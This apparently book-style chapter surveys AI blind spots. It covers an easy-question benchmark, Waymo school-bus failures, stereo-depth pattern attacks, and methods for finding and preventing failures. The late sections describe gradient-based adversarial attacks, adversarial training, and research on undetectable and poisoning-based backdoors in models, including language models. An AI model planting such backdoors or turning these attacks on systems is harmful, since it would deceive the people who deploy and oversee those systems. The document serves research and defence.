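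## Tests of current models and failures reported from use

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often current language models get easy questions wrong, using questions chosen to be easy for people and awkward for models.

### How Google chose the questions

The benchmark, which Google published in November 2026, has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three close variants that need the same skill. In one family, the model receives a picture of coloured words and must list the colours of certain letters. The variants change the picture and ask for different letters, such as the third letter of each word or every vowel. Of the 544 questions, 316 include images and 228 are text only.

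Kelly and colleagues first collected model failures that people had shared on social media. They sorted these by the skill involved and wrote new questions of each kind. A question had to be solvable without special knowledge, and a wrong answer to it had to look absurd. At least one of five existing models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. For each variant of a question, at least one of seven models had to get it wrong.

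This left 315 families. Four people then tried each original question with pen and paper, without a calculator or search engine. Kelly and colleagues dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people solved the original question. They dropped another 115 after checking for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task.

On the originals that remained, a single person was right 90.8% of the time and typically took about a minute. That accuracy is high partly because the filter removed every question with a success rate below 75%. On all 315 originals, accuracy was 80.3%.

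### One try and sixteen tries

The test covered 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no access to tools such as code or web search. Each model answered every question six times. If $c$ of the six answers are right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4},$$

which is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 right answers out of 16. The average over all families is the benchmark's measure of the reliability floor. It is strict: a single wrong answer among the 24 that a model gives to a family cuts that family's score from 1 to 1/3.

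The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their reliability floors averaged 85.8%. This looks like a steep drop, yet it is much smaller than it would be if the errors were random. A model that gave a wrong answer 3% of the time, independently on every try, would get all 16 right with probability

$$0.97^{16}\approx 0.61.$$

So the errors must cluster on particular questions. At the other extreme, suppose a model always fails 3% of the questions and always solves the rest, with the bad questions scattered at random among the families. A family is then free of bad questions with probability $0.97^4\approx0.89$, which is close to what the best models achieved. The same comparison works for individual models:

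| Model | Right on one try | 16 out of 16, if errors were independent | 16 out of 16, if errors always repeated | Actual reliability floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 91% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 84% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 76% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 22% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest floor, solved 97.9% of questions at least once in four tries and 97.5% on all four. Nearly all its errors therefore come from about a dozen questions that it almost never gets right. The weaker models' errors are less consistent. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

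Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying capability, because the models gave at least one right answer in 16 in nearly every family of questions. This test is very lenient, since a model that always solves three of a family's four questions and never the fourth would pass. Passing therefore doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra has whatever skill it needs for the dozen questions it does badly on.

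### Do the errors form a class?

A blind spot is a class of inputs, so a single question that a model reliably gets wrong is not enough to show one. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others, even though the families were natural candidates for such classes. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one question.

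Different models nevertheless tended to fail the same question. In families where at least three models made errors, the worst question accounted for 61% of the failed tries on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random question in the family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions together produced 11. The writers of that question probably changed something that affects the models without meaning to. A wrong reference answer would produce the same pattern, although this family had passed a manual check, and an AI audit of the wrong answers found only 3% possibly correct or defensible.

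Claude Fable 5.2, used as a judge, classified 73% of wrong answers as misperceptions of an image, and a second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, classified 72% that way. These labels are approximate, since people only spot-checked them. Images accompany 58% of the questions, so these shares imply that the error rate was at least about twice as high with an image as without one. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, repeatedly caused errors.

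More reasoning before answering helped Gemini 4 Carbon little on visual questions. When it reasoned less, its floor on mathematical and procedural questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its floor on visual questions fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Tree search in Go is similarly limited when the network misjudges a position.

Another 8% of wrong answers look like shortcuts. The models accepted a false premise, or they gave the textbook answer to a famous riddle even though the writers had changed a crucial detail. In the training data, the familiar wording nearly always appears with the familiar answer.

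People had trouble with different kinds of questions than the models did. On the 315 originals, people did worst on mathematical and procedural questions (76%) and best on visual ones (84%). On the final originals, the models did best on mathematical and procedural questions (98%) and worst on visual ones (83%). Across 19 narrower skills, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

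### What the selection rules out

Each question was included only if at least one model got it wrong, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. A model could answer 99.99% of everyday easy questions correctly and still do badly on this test. The 73% figure depends on how many visual questions the writers included and how hard they worked to find ones that models fail, so it doesn't show that most everyday errors are visual.

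The comparison with people is also lopsided, because each question had to be one that a model got wrong and people could solve. Even so, on a single try the best models beat the 90.8% that people scored on the originals. Nobody measured a human reliability floor. If a person's slips were independent, 90.8% per question would give only $0.908^{16}\approx21\%$ over 16 tries, and if they always recurred on the same questions, it would give $0.908^4\approx68\%$. The best models may well be more reliable on these questions than a person without a calculator, but their errors are surprising because of which questions they miss.

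Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the scores do not simply result from selecting questions against those models. Later models from the same companies may still share weaknesses with the ones the writers used. Those weaknesses are not fixed, however, since GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that was also outside the selection panel, had a floor of 54.2%, compared with 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

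### Jagged performance as gaps in knowledge

Researchers call performance "jagged" when a system does very well on some tasks and badly on others that seem no harder. Three papers from 2026 offer general explanations for this.

The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats it as a matter of irregular coverage. Imagine all questions laid out along a line, with similar ones close together. The model knows the answers at randomly scattered points and interpolates between them, while the true answer wanders up and down at random along the line. For a question $x$ between two known points $a$ and $b$, the expected squared error is

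$$\frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}.$$

This is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. It reaches 0.5 in the middle of a gap of length 2 and reaches 2 in the middle of a gap of length 8.

Suppose half the gaps have length 2 and half have length 8. The average gap is 5, but the long gaps cover 80% of the line, so the average gap around a randomly chosen question is $0.2\times2+0.8\times8=6.8$. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox, and Gans uses it to explain why users meet more failures than an average benchmark score suggests. The explanation works only if the benchmark gives every gap equal weight, because a benchmark that draws its questions the way users do would already reflect how often they land in long gaps.

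Doubling the number of known points shrinks the gaps to 1 and 4. Every error halves, but errors in the long gaps are still four times as large as those in the short ones, and the long gaps still cover 80% of the line. Gans's model predicts that larger AI models will make smaller errors without their performance becoming more even. Testing this directly would require placing real questions on such a line and locating the points a language model knows, and there is no agreed way to do either.

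The results of Humanity's First Exam only partly fit this picture. Expected error changes smoothly along Gans's line, so close variants of a failed question should usually be unreliable too, but most were not. Perhaps questions that look similar to a person are far apart for a model.

### Jagged performance as uneven training

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, look for the cause in gradient descent. Let $C_i$ measure performance on skill $i$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss. A training step of size $\eta$ changes $C_i$ by roughly $-\eta\,\nabla C_i\cdot g$, and Shu and Wei define the skill's share of the step as

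$$E_i=\frac{|\nabla C_i\cdot g|}{\sum_j|\nabla C_j\cdot g|}.$$

If a training step improves one skill by 9 units and another by 1, the first skill gets 90% of the total improvement and the second gets 10%. Skills that barely affect the loss get a small share and stay weak, however long training continues.

The paper's main theorem states that if skills receive uneven shares of the updates over the whole of training, they must improve unevenly, apart from a small error term. This requires a stronger assumption than those listed. Suppose one skill gets ten times as much of the updates as another, but during the steps that train the second skill, each unit of update brings ten times as much improvement. The two skills then improve equally. The listed assumptions allow this case, so the theorem is false as stated, though the intuition behind it may still be right in many cases.

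Shu and Wei make five explicit predictions but ran no experiments to test them. They expect early concentration of the updates to predict later jaggedness better than a model's size does, and they expect scaling with a narrow objective to leave some jaggedness in place. Adding an objective for a neglected skill should revive that skill. Penalising concentration should even out the skills but somewhat weaken the strongest ones, and it should weaken them less where the skills support each other. A researcher could test all five predictions on small networks, though the results would depend on how one divides performance into skills.

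Evidence on added objectives is mixed so far. One objective enabled a transformer to learn multiplication, but another made the networks in Tsiokos's study of jagged competence misread more boards.

### Jagged performance as missing data

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that models are weak where human thinking leaves few traces in text and images. People rarely write down how they noticed that a plan was failing or why they dropped it, so the training data contains the finished work but little of the process. Besides such self-monitoring, the weak areas they list include adapting to new rules, learning throughout life and understanding other people's feelings.

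As their main illustration, Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web page with three chess puzzles in which White can give checkmate in one move. The models wrote competent code for the board but most often failed by choosing illegal positions. When the researchers gave a coding agent repeated feedback, it kept proposing positions itself instead of using the chess library it had already loaded to check them. The researchers expect newer models to get this example right.

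Mineault and colleagues also divide the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time by the length it completes half the time. If the chance of a fatal error were the same in every minute, the ratio would be $\ln(1/0.8)/\ln 2\approx0.32$. The ratio stayed at about 0.2 from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, while the task length for 50% success grew from four minutes to 16 hours. For people it is about 0.04, so those who get through the early part of a long task are much more likely to finish. Mineault and colleagues see this as a sign that people recover from errors better than models do. But a group of people with very different abilities would also produce a low ratio, because the weakest fail on short tasks and the strongest finish long ones.

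One way to test this account is to collect the missing data and train models on them. Mineault and colleagues propose recording people thinking aloud, tracking their eye movements and measuring their brain activity, with about 500 hours of data as a first milestone. If models trained on such data improved no more than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data, that would count against the account.

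The visual errors in Humanity's First Exam don't fit well with the idea that models fail where training data is scarce. Pictures are common in training data, and Mineault and colleagues use a classification that lists visual perception among the abilities AI has mastered. However, the classification rates spatial representation and visual reasoning lower, and many of the exam's visual errors concern position. Captions may also seldom state how many keys are on a ring or where an arrow points. In that case, the missing data would be ordinary descriptions, which are much cheaper to collect than brain recordings.

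### Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses

Unlike benchmarks, reports from use include failures that nobody set out to find. In one well-documented case, vehicles from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and along the other side past the stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, learned of this from the media and opened an investigation in October. The opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), reports that Waymo's cars drive about two million miles a week and rates the likelihood of earlier similar incidents as high.

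In November 2025, Tanya Topka of NHTSA sent Waymo an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asking about 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children board and leave buses. According to The Robot Report, five of the incidents happened after Waymo told the district that software updates would solve the problem.

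Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that change, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would move off to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It had installed a correction on every affected vehicle by 17 November.

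The failures fit the definition of a blind spot because they occur in an easily described class of situations, while the cars drive well in most others. Waymo told The Robot Report that its vehicles have twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do. But the recall report doesn't show that gradient descent caused the failures. By Waymo's account, a new prediction method and an existing feature worked badly together, and it is unclear from the report whether the prediction method was a trained network.

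A later incident had a different immediate cause, a remote worker's wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, states that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

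In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's software fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused them. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

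### Stripes that distort depth

Some failures of AI systems come from a problem that systems without any training share. Many robots and vehicles judge distance with two cameras set side by side. An object appears at slightly different places in the two images, and the nearer it is, the larger the shift. If $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the distance between the cameras and $d$ the shift in pixels, the distance to the object is

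$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}.$$

To find $d$, the system must match each point in one image with the same point in the other. A repeated pattern offers several equally good matches. For example, if two cameras 12 cm apart with a focal length of 1,000 pixels view a striped board 12 metres away, the true shift is 10 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels, a shift of 15 matches just as well and gives a distance of 8 metres, while a shift of 5 gives 24.

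University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a trial in which Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The pattern caused an autonomous vehicle's perception system to underestimate the distance to part of the vehicle ahead by enough to trigger automatic braking. A small patch of pattern can be enough to cause the error. An attacker could exploit this weakness, but an ordinary fence can also trigger it. The team found it in every kind of system they tested, including AI models and hand-written algorithms.

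The hand-written algorithms fail too, so training can't be the only cause. The two images alone may not contain enough information to pick the right match. A trained model could use other cues, such as the size of a familiar car, but the AI models in the test evidently didn't use them well enough. Rampazzi's team therefore changed how the systems handle repeated patterns instead of only adding examples of them to the training data.

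### Why incident reports rarely identify the cause

Someone who sees a Waymo car pass a school bus can't tell whether the software missed the flashing lights, misjudged what the bus would do, followed a badly designed rule or received a wrong answer from a remote worker. Usually only the company has the evidence needed to tell these causes apart.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
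|---|---|
| Gaps in the training data | Failures concentrate on buses, roads or lighting that are rare in the data, and adding such examples removes them |
| The training method | Retraining on the same data with a different objective or optimiser removes the failures |
| Engineering of rules and components | Replaying the recorded encounter with one rule switched off, or with the older prediction software, changes the outcome |
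| Remote assistance | The log shows a wrong answer from a person |

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) shows how much information an investigator has to request. The agency asked for video of every incident, the software's planned path, its predictions of others' movements, the role of remote staff and every relevant change to the system since March 2020. In the recall report that Waymo filed a week later, the field for the cause is blank, although the description of the defect gives much of the same information.

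NHTSA also asked how many stopped school buses each vehicle had encountered. Without that number, nobody can work out a failure rate or tell whether more incidents result from worse software or more driving. The incident counts are also hard to compare, because Waymo's 12 citations cover one specific fault, while the Austin district's total covers illegal passes in one city, whatever their cause. That total had reached 20 when CBS News published *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Buses with stop-arm cameras also record violations that would go unnoticed elsewhere.

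Researchers could alter the pneumonia detector's training data to show that it relied on hospital marks, but they cannot control conditions on a public road in the same way. Even if the correction in Waymo's November 2025 update stopped the incidents, some doubt about their cause would remain, because the update also changed other parts of how the cars behave around school buses.

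## Ways of finding blind spots before others do

The simplest way to look for blind spots is to run a system on a random sample of ordinary inputs and check its answers. This requires no access to the system's internals, but it works badly for rare failures. If the system fails on each input with probability $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean run:

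$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n.$$

A system that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of 0.03%, which is 300 failures a day if people use it a million times a day. A failure that occurs once in a million inputs has only a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests.

The bound also applies only to inputs from the same source as the sample. If a ring of stones had decided none of the 57 million games that KataGo played against itself, the bound would be about one loss to a ring in 19 million games. The cyclic adversary still won almost every time, because it steered each game towards a ring.

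Developers can also collect failures that users have shared online, as Kelly and colleagues did before writing the questions for Humanity's First Exam, but somebody has to run into those failures first. Developers can instead search for failures deliberately.

### Following the gradient

A tester who has a network's weights can hold them fixed and change the input to raise the loss. The usual method repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

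$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x\text{loss}(f_\theta(x_t),y)\big).$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ returns any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original to the limit. For example, with $\varepsilon=0.03$ and $\alpha=0.01$, a pixel that starts at 0.50 moves to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 and then stops, provided its gradient stays positive. If the gradient's sign changes, the pixel's value moves back down, which a single large step could not do. The search can get stuck, so testers usually repeat it from several random starting points within the allowed range.

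This takes little computation compared with training. Training a network on 50,000 images for 100 passes involves processing five million images. Attacking 1,000 images with 50 steps each takes 50,000 similar computations, about 1% as many.

A gradient-based search for errors covers only inputs close to the ones the tester starts with, so it will not turn a cow in a meadow into a cow on a beach. It can also fail when a defence makes the gradient uninformative without removing the errors. Text is harder to search than images because a word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can, so testers have to replace whole words. Testers who don't have the network's weights can estimate the gradient from many queries, or attack a similar network and hope that the attack also works on the target.

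### Training an opponent

In games, a tester can train an adversary against a frozen copy of the program, as researchers did with KataGo. This training searches over whole strategies and requires running the program a very large number of times. The successful attacks on Go programs used from 0.13% to more than 400% of the target's training compute.

An adversary also tends to keep exploiting the first weakness that lets it win. All nine adversaries in the Go arms race attacked rings, so they revealed little about the rest of KataGo's play. When an adversary fails, the program may be sound or the adversary's training may have stalled, and the win rate alone doesn't show which.

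### A varied set of failures on a football pitch

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024), Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues presented MADRID, a method that collects many different failures. They tried it on TiZero, a program that plays simulated 11-a-side football and had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster, partly by self-play.

Each test starts from an arrangement of 20 players and the ball. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and stores, for each cell, the arrangement with the ball in that cell on which TiZero has done worst so far. It then picks a stored arrangement, shifts the players and the ball by small random amounts, and runs the game from there. If TiZero does worse than it did on the arrangement stored for the cell the ball is now in, the new arrangement replaces the old one. This form of evolutionary search doesn't need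 access to TiZero's weights or gradients, but it does need a simulator that can start from any position.

A bad result might only mean that the starting position was hopeless. MADRID therefore compares TiZero with a reference player $R$ in the same position, using the score

$$V(R,T)-V(T,T),$$

where $T$ is TiZero and $V$ is the first team's average result against the second, with 1 for scoring a goal, −1 for conceding one and 0 for neither. Suppose the reference player scores in three of four attempts and nobody scores in the fourth, for an average of 0.75. If TiZero concedes once in four attempts from the same position and nobody scores in the others, its average is −0.25 and the difference is 1. The 51 reference players were three simple bots and 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training, and MADRID kept a separate set of arrangements for each.

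On random arrangements, TiZero was slightly better than the reference players. On about 90% of the arrangements that MADRID found, a nominally weaker player did better than TiZero. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an attacker could walk the ball past three defenders.

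A football coach could understand and correct these mistakes, which makes them more useful than a win rate alone. But the 90% figure doesn't measure how often TiZero makes mistakes in a match, since many of the arrangements may never arise in real play. Each score also came from only four attempts, and shots in the game depend partly on chance. Keeping the highest of many such scores favours lucky ones. MADRID can also miss a weakness that TiZero shares with every reference player, and most of those players were earlier versions of TiZero. Samvelyan and colleagues say that training opponents takes more compute than MADRID, but they give no figures.

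A similar search works on language models, using prompts instead of player positions. Samvelyan (2024) reports in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that this search helped test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

### Driving chess models into illegal moves

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small transformers to continue written records of chess games. They call a model sound if its next move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. On test games, the models with the most training data chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

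To find the exceptions, an attacker played White against each model. On each turn, the attacker checked how much probability the model would give its most likely illegal reply after each legal move, and played the move that made this probability highest. The attack needs the rules of chess and the model's output probabilities, but not its weights. Balogh and Jelasity ran it from 1,000 openings taken from each model's training data.

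None of the models was sound. The table shows how often models trained in the ordinary way, to predict the next symbol in the record, made an illegal move. At each step, the models sampled from their four most likely symbols.

| Training games | Illegal move against random legal play | Illegal move against the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 96% | 99.8% |
| 2 million random games | 89% | 99.5% |
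| 10 million random games | 70% | 96% |
| 500,000 high-quality games | 95% | 99.8% |
| 8 million games by chess engines | 33% | 79% |
| 16 million human games | 25% | 65% |

More data helped, and skilled games seem to have helped more than random ones, since the model trained on 8 million engine games did better than the one trained on 10 million random games. But the model trained on human games looked better partly because the test began from familiar openings. When this model always chose its most likely continuation, the attacker succeeded in about 39% of games from those openings, 67% of games that began after 20 random legal moves, and 86% of those that began after 60. Balogh and Jelasity think the model avoids errors by steering towards familiar positions, without having learned the rules in general.

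They also tried training models to predict all the legal moves in a position instead of the one that was played. On the human games, this raised the attacker's success from 65% to 98%, even though one might expect it to teach the rules better. Game length probably explains part of the increase, because many of these models suddenly broke down after 150 moves, the length of the longest game in the training data.

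The attacker looks only one move ahead, so a better search could succeed more often. The method also depends on a rule that determines whether each answer is allowed, as in chess. Most uses of language models have no such rule.

### Grouping the errors

A developer can look for what a model's known errors have in common. Slice discovery tools automate this for image classifiers. They take labelled images that the classifier has not trained on, turn each into a list of numbers (often the network's internal activity), and find groups of images with similar numbers and a high error rate. A person then tries to describe each group, for example as "stop signs in snow".

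Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary network's blind spots, so it is hard to know what a tool has missed. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* therefore tested tools on networks with deliberately created blind spots. The networks had to say whether a picture of simple shapes contained a square. To create a blind spot for pictures with both a square and a circle, for example, the researchers gave all such training pictures the wrong label. They built 100 cases with one to three blind spots each. A blind spot counted as found if a tool's groups of images covered at least 80% of it, including only groups in which at least 80% of the images belonged to that blind spot.

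| Tool | Found in pictures of shapes | Found in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

The results on photographs look better than they are because the researchers lowered both thresholds to 50% for those tests. The tools did worse when a network had several blind spots, and they tended to merge these into one group. Most tools also did worse on narrower blind spots.

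The same researchers developed PlaneSpot, and it doesn't lead in every comparison. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compared four tools on a benchmark of 886 prepared cases, and PlaneSpot usually ranked last. Blind spots created with wrong labels may also differ from those that arise on their own.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested two of the tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, on a network's natural errors. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of photographs and described where they thought the network did badly. The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that type of object in general. The descriptions were correct 73% of the time for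 Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for random collections of errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random collections was statistically significant.

Descriptions that fitted most of the images in a group were no more likely to be correct than those that fitted fewer. Because the tools select for errors, the images they return can be misleading. Suppose a network recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. A tool that returns only the other 10% produces a coherent group with zero accuracy, even though the network has no blind spot for zebras with people. Checking every description on new images, as Johnson and colleagues did, avoids this mistake, but it doesn't help with situations that are missing from the data altogether.

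### Scoring a model concept by concept

Language models answer questions on so many subjects that an average benchmark score can hide a weak area. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, break the score down with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Gorton and Lewis used to study superposition. Each of its features ideally corresponds to one concept, such as dates or palindromes, and software labels each feature in words.

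Let $m(i)$ be the model's mark on question $i$, between 0 and 1, and let $s_c(i)$ be how strongly concept $c$ is active in that question, averaged over its tokens. The model's score for the concept on one benchmark is

$$\frac{\sum_i m(i)\,s_c(i)}{\sum_i s_c(i)}.$$

Suppose a concept has strengths of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 in four questions, and the model gets only the first one wrong. Its accuracy is 75%, but its score for the concept is $(0.3+0.1)/1.0=0.4$. If it scores 0.6 for the same concept on a second benchmark, its overall score is 0.5.

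Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to five small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 4B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama. Across ten benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B did best on concepts such as programming and offering to help, and worst on concepts such as addition, palindromes, writing dates and times, and politely refusing a request. They also found 314 concepts that were almost entirely missing from the benchmarks, including some about the assistant explaining why it needs more information.

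A low score doesn't prove that the model is bad at the concept. If addition appears mainly in the hardest mathematics problems, it will score low even if the model always adds correctly. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Writing easy questions about the concept and then varying their difficulty could test for it. The scores were stable when the researchers repeatedly dropped a fifth of the questions, but that tests only for noise and can't separate the effect of the concept from that of the questions' difficulty.

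The method also needs access to a model's internal activity, and it covers only concepts that the autoencoder represents. If a model never formed a concept, the method can't detect its absence. Using another model's autoencoder helps only if the other model has the concept.

A model can also represent a concept without using it. Balogh and Jelasity fitted linear probes that read the position of the pieces from their chess models' internal activity. When a model trained on a large dataset made an illegal move, the move was usually also illegal in the probe's reconstruction of the board. The correct position was available inside the model but evidently had little influence on the move.

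### What formal verification can certify

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated region. One simple method passes ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and a tiny network computes

$$\sigma(x_1-x_2)+\sigma(x_2-x_1),$$

where $\sigma$ is ReLU. Each term lies between 0 and 0.2, so the method guarantees that the output is at most 0.4. In fact it can't exceed 0.2, because at most one of the terms is above zero. If the tester needs to prove that the output stays below 0.3, the simple method fails even though the claim is true.

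An exact method would consider the cases $x_1\ge x_2$ and $x_1<x_2$ separately and find the limit of 0.2. But the number of cases can double with each additional neuron, so verifying a large network usually means accepting looser bounds.

A typical certificate for an image classifier guarantees that no change of up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel will alter the label of one photograph. This is stronger evidence than surviving any number of attacks, but it doesn't cover other photographs or prove that the label was right. Nobody can certify that a car recognises every stopped school bus without first defining mathematically which camera images show one. The rules of chess are exact, but there are far too many legal sequences of moves to check one by one. Balogh and Jelasity call their approach verification, although it can only disprove soundness.

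### Planted flaws that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that someone can hide a flaw from every practical test. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

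Their first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, a dishonest trainer can plant such a flaw whatever the training procedure. A tester who lacks the key and can only run the classifier cannot efficiently distinguish it from an honestly trained one, where "efficiently" means in a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

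A second theorem covers testers who can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to a particular way of training networks with one hidden layer and assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The trainer can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and needs to tamper only with the random numbers.

This also limits verification. If honest training of this kind always produced robust networks, an efficient verifier that never certified a flawed network would still have to reject almost all honestly trained ones, because it couldn't distinguish them from flawed ones.

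The theorems don't necessarily apply to blind spots that arise by accident. A planted flaw is undetectable because someone designed it around a secret key, whereas ordinary training uses no such key and isn't designed to hide failures. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone can potentially exploit natural adversarial examples, and gradient-based search finds them easily in ordinary image classifiers.

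Kaneko (2026) gives a further reason in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose a secret rule decides which inputs trigger a flaw, and the rule enters training only through the labels of the examples. If the trained network follows the rule on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. A rule too hard to learn can't be planted this way.

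Kaneko tested this on four language models with rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on whether the number in a secret position was in the upper half of its range. The attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Another rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, modulo 1,024. On that rule, both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50%, which is chance, for much the same reason that gradient descent fails to learn parity.

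Accidental blind spots come from the data and the training procedure. Nobody has written a secret into the weights, so these blind spots are unlikely to have cryptographic protection, but they can still be hard to find. Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of the flaw, and getting the first example of an accidental blind spot, such as KataGo's weakness with rings, is often the hardest part.

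## Trials of ways to prevent blind spots

The obvious remedy for inputs that a model gets wrong is to train the model on them. Adversarial training does this at every training step by altering inputs to make the current model err, then training the model on the altered inputs.

### Training on the worst allowed change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

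$$\min_\theta\ E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The condition $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$ means that no value in the image changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The inner maximum is an attack on one image. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the loss comes from the attacked images. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the usual average loss.

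On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255 and $\varepsilon=8$, one round goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and shift each pixel value randomly by up to 8.
2. Change the pixel values in seven gradient steps of size 2 that raise the loss, and cut back any value that has moved more than 8 from the original.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their original labels, and update the weights once.

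The next round needs new alterations, because the update has changed which ones are worst.

Step 3 treats the alteration as fixed, even though the worst alteration depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this. At a maximum, moving $\delta$ slightly has no first-order effect on the loss, so only the direct effect of the weights matters. Training in practice doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, since ReLU has a kink and seven steps find only an approximate maximum. The loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

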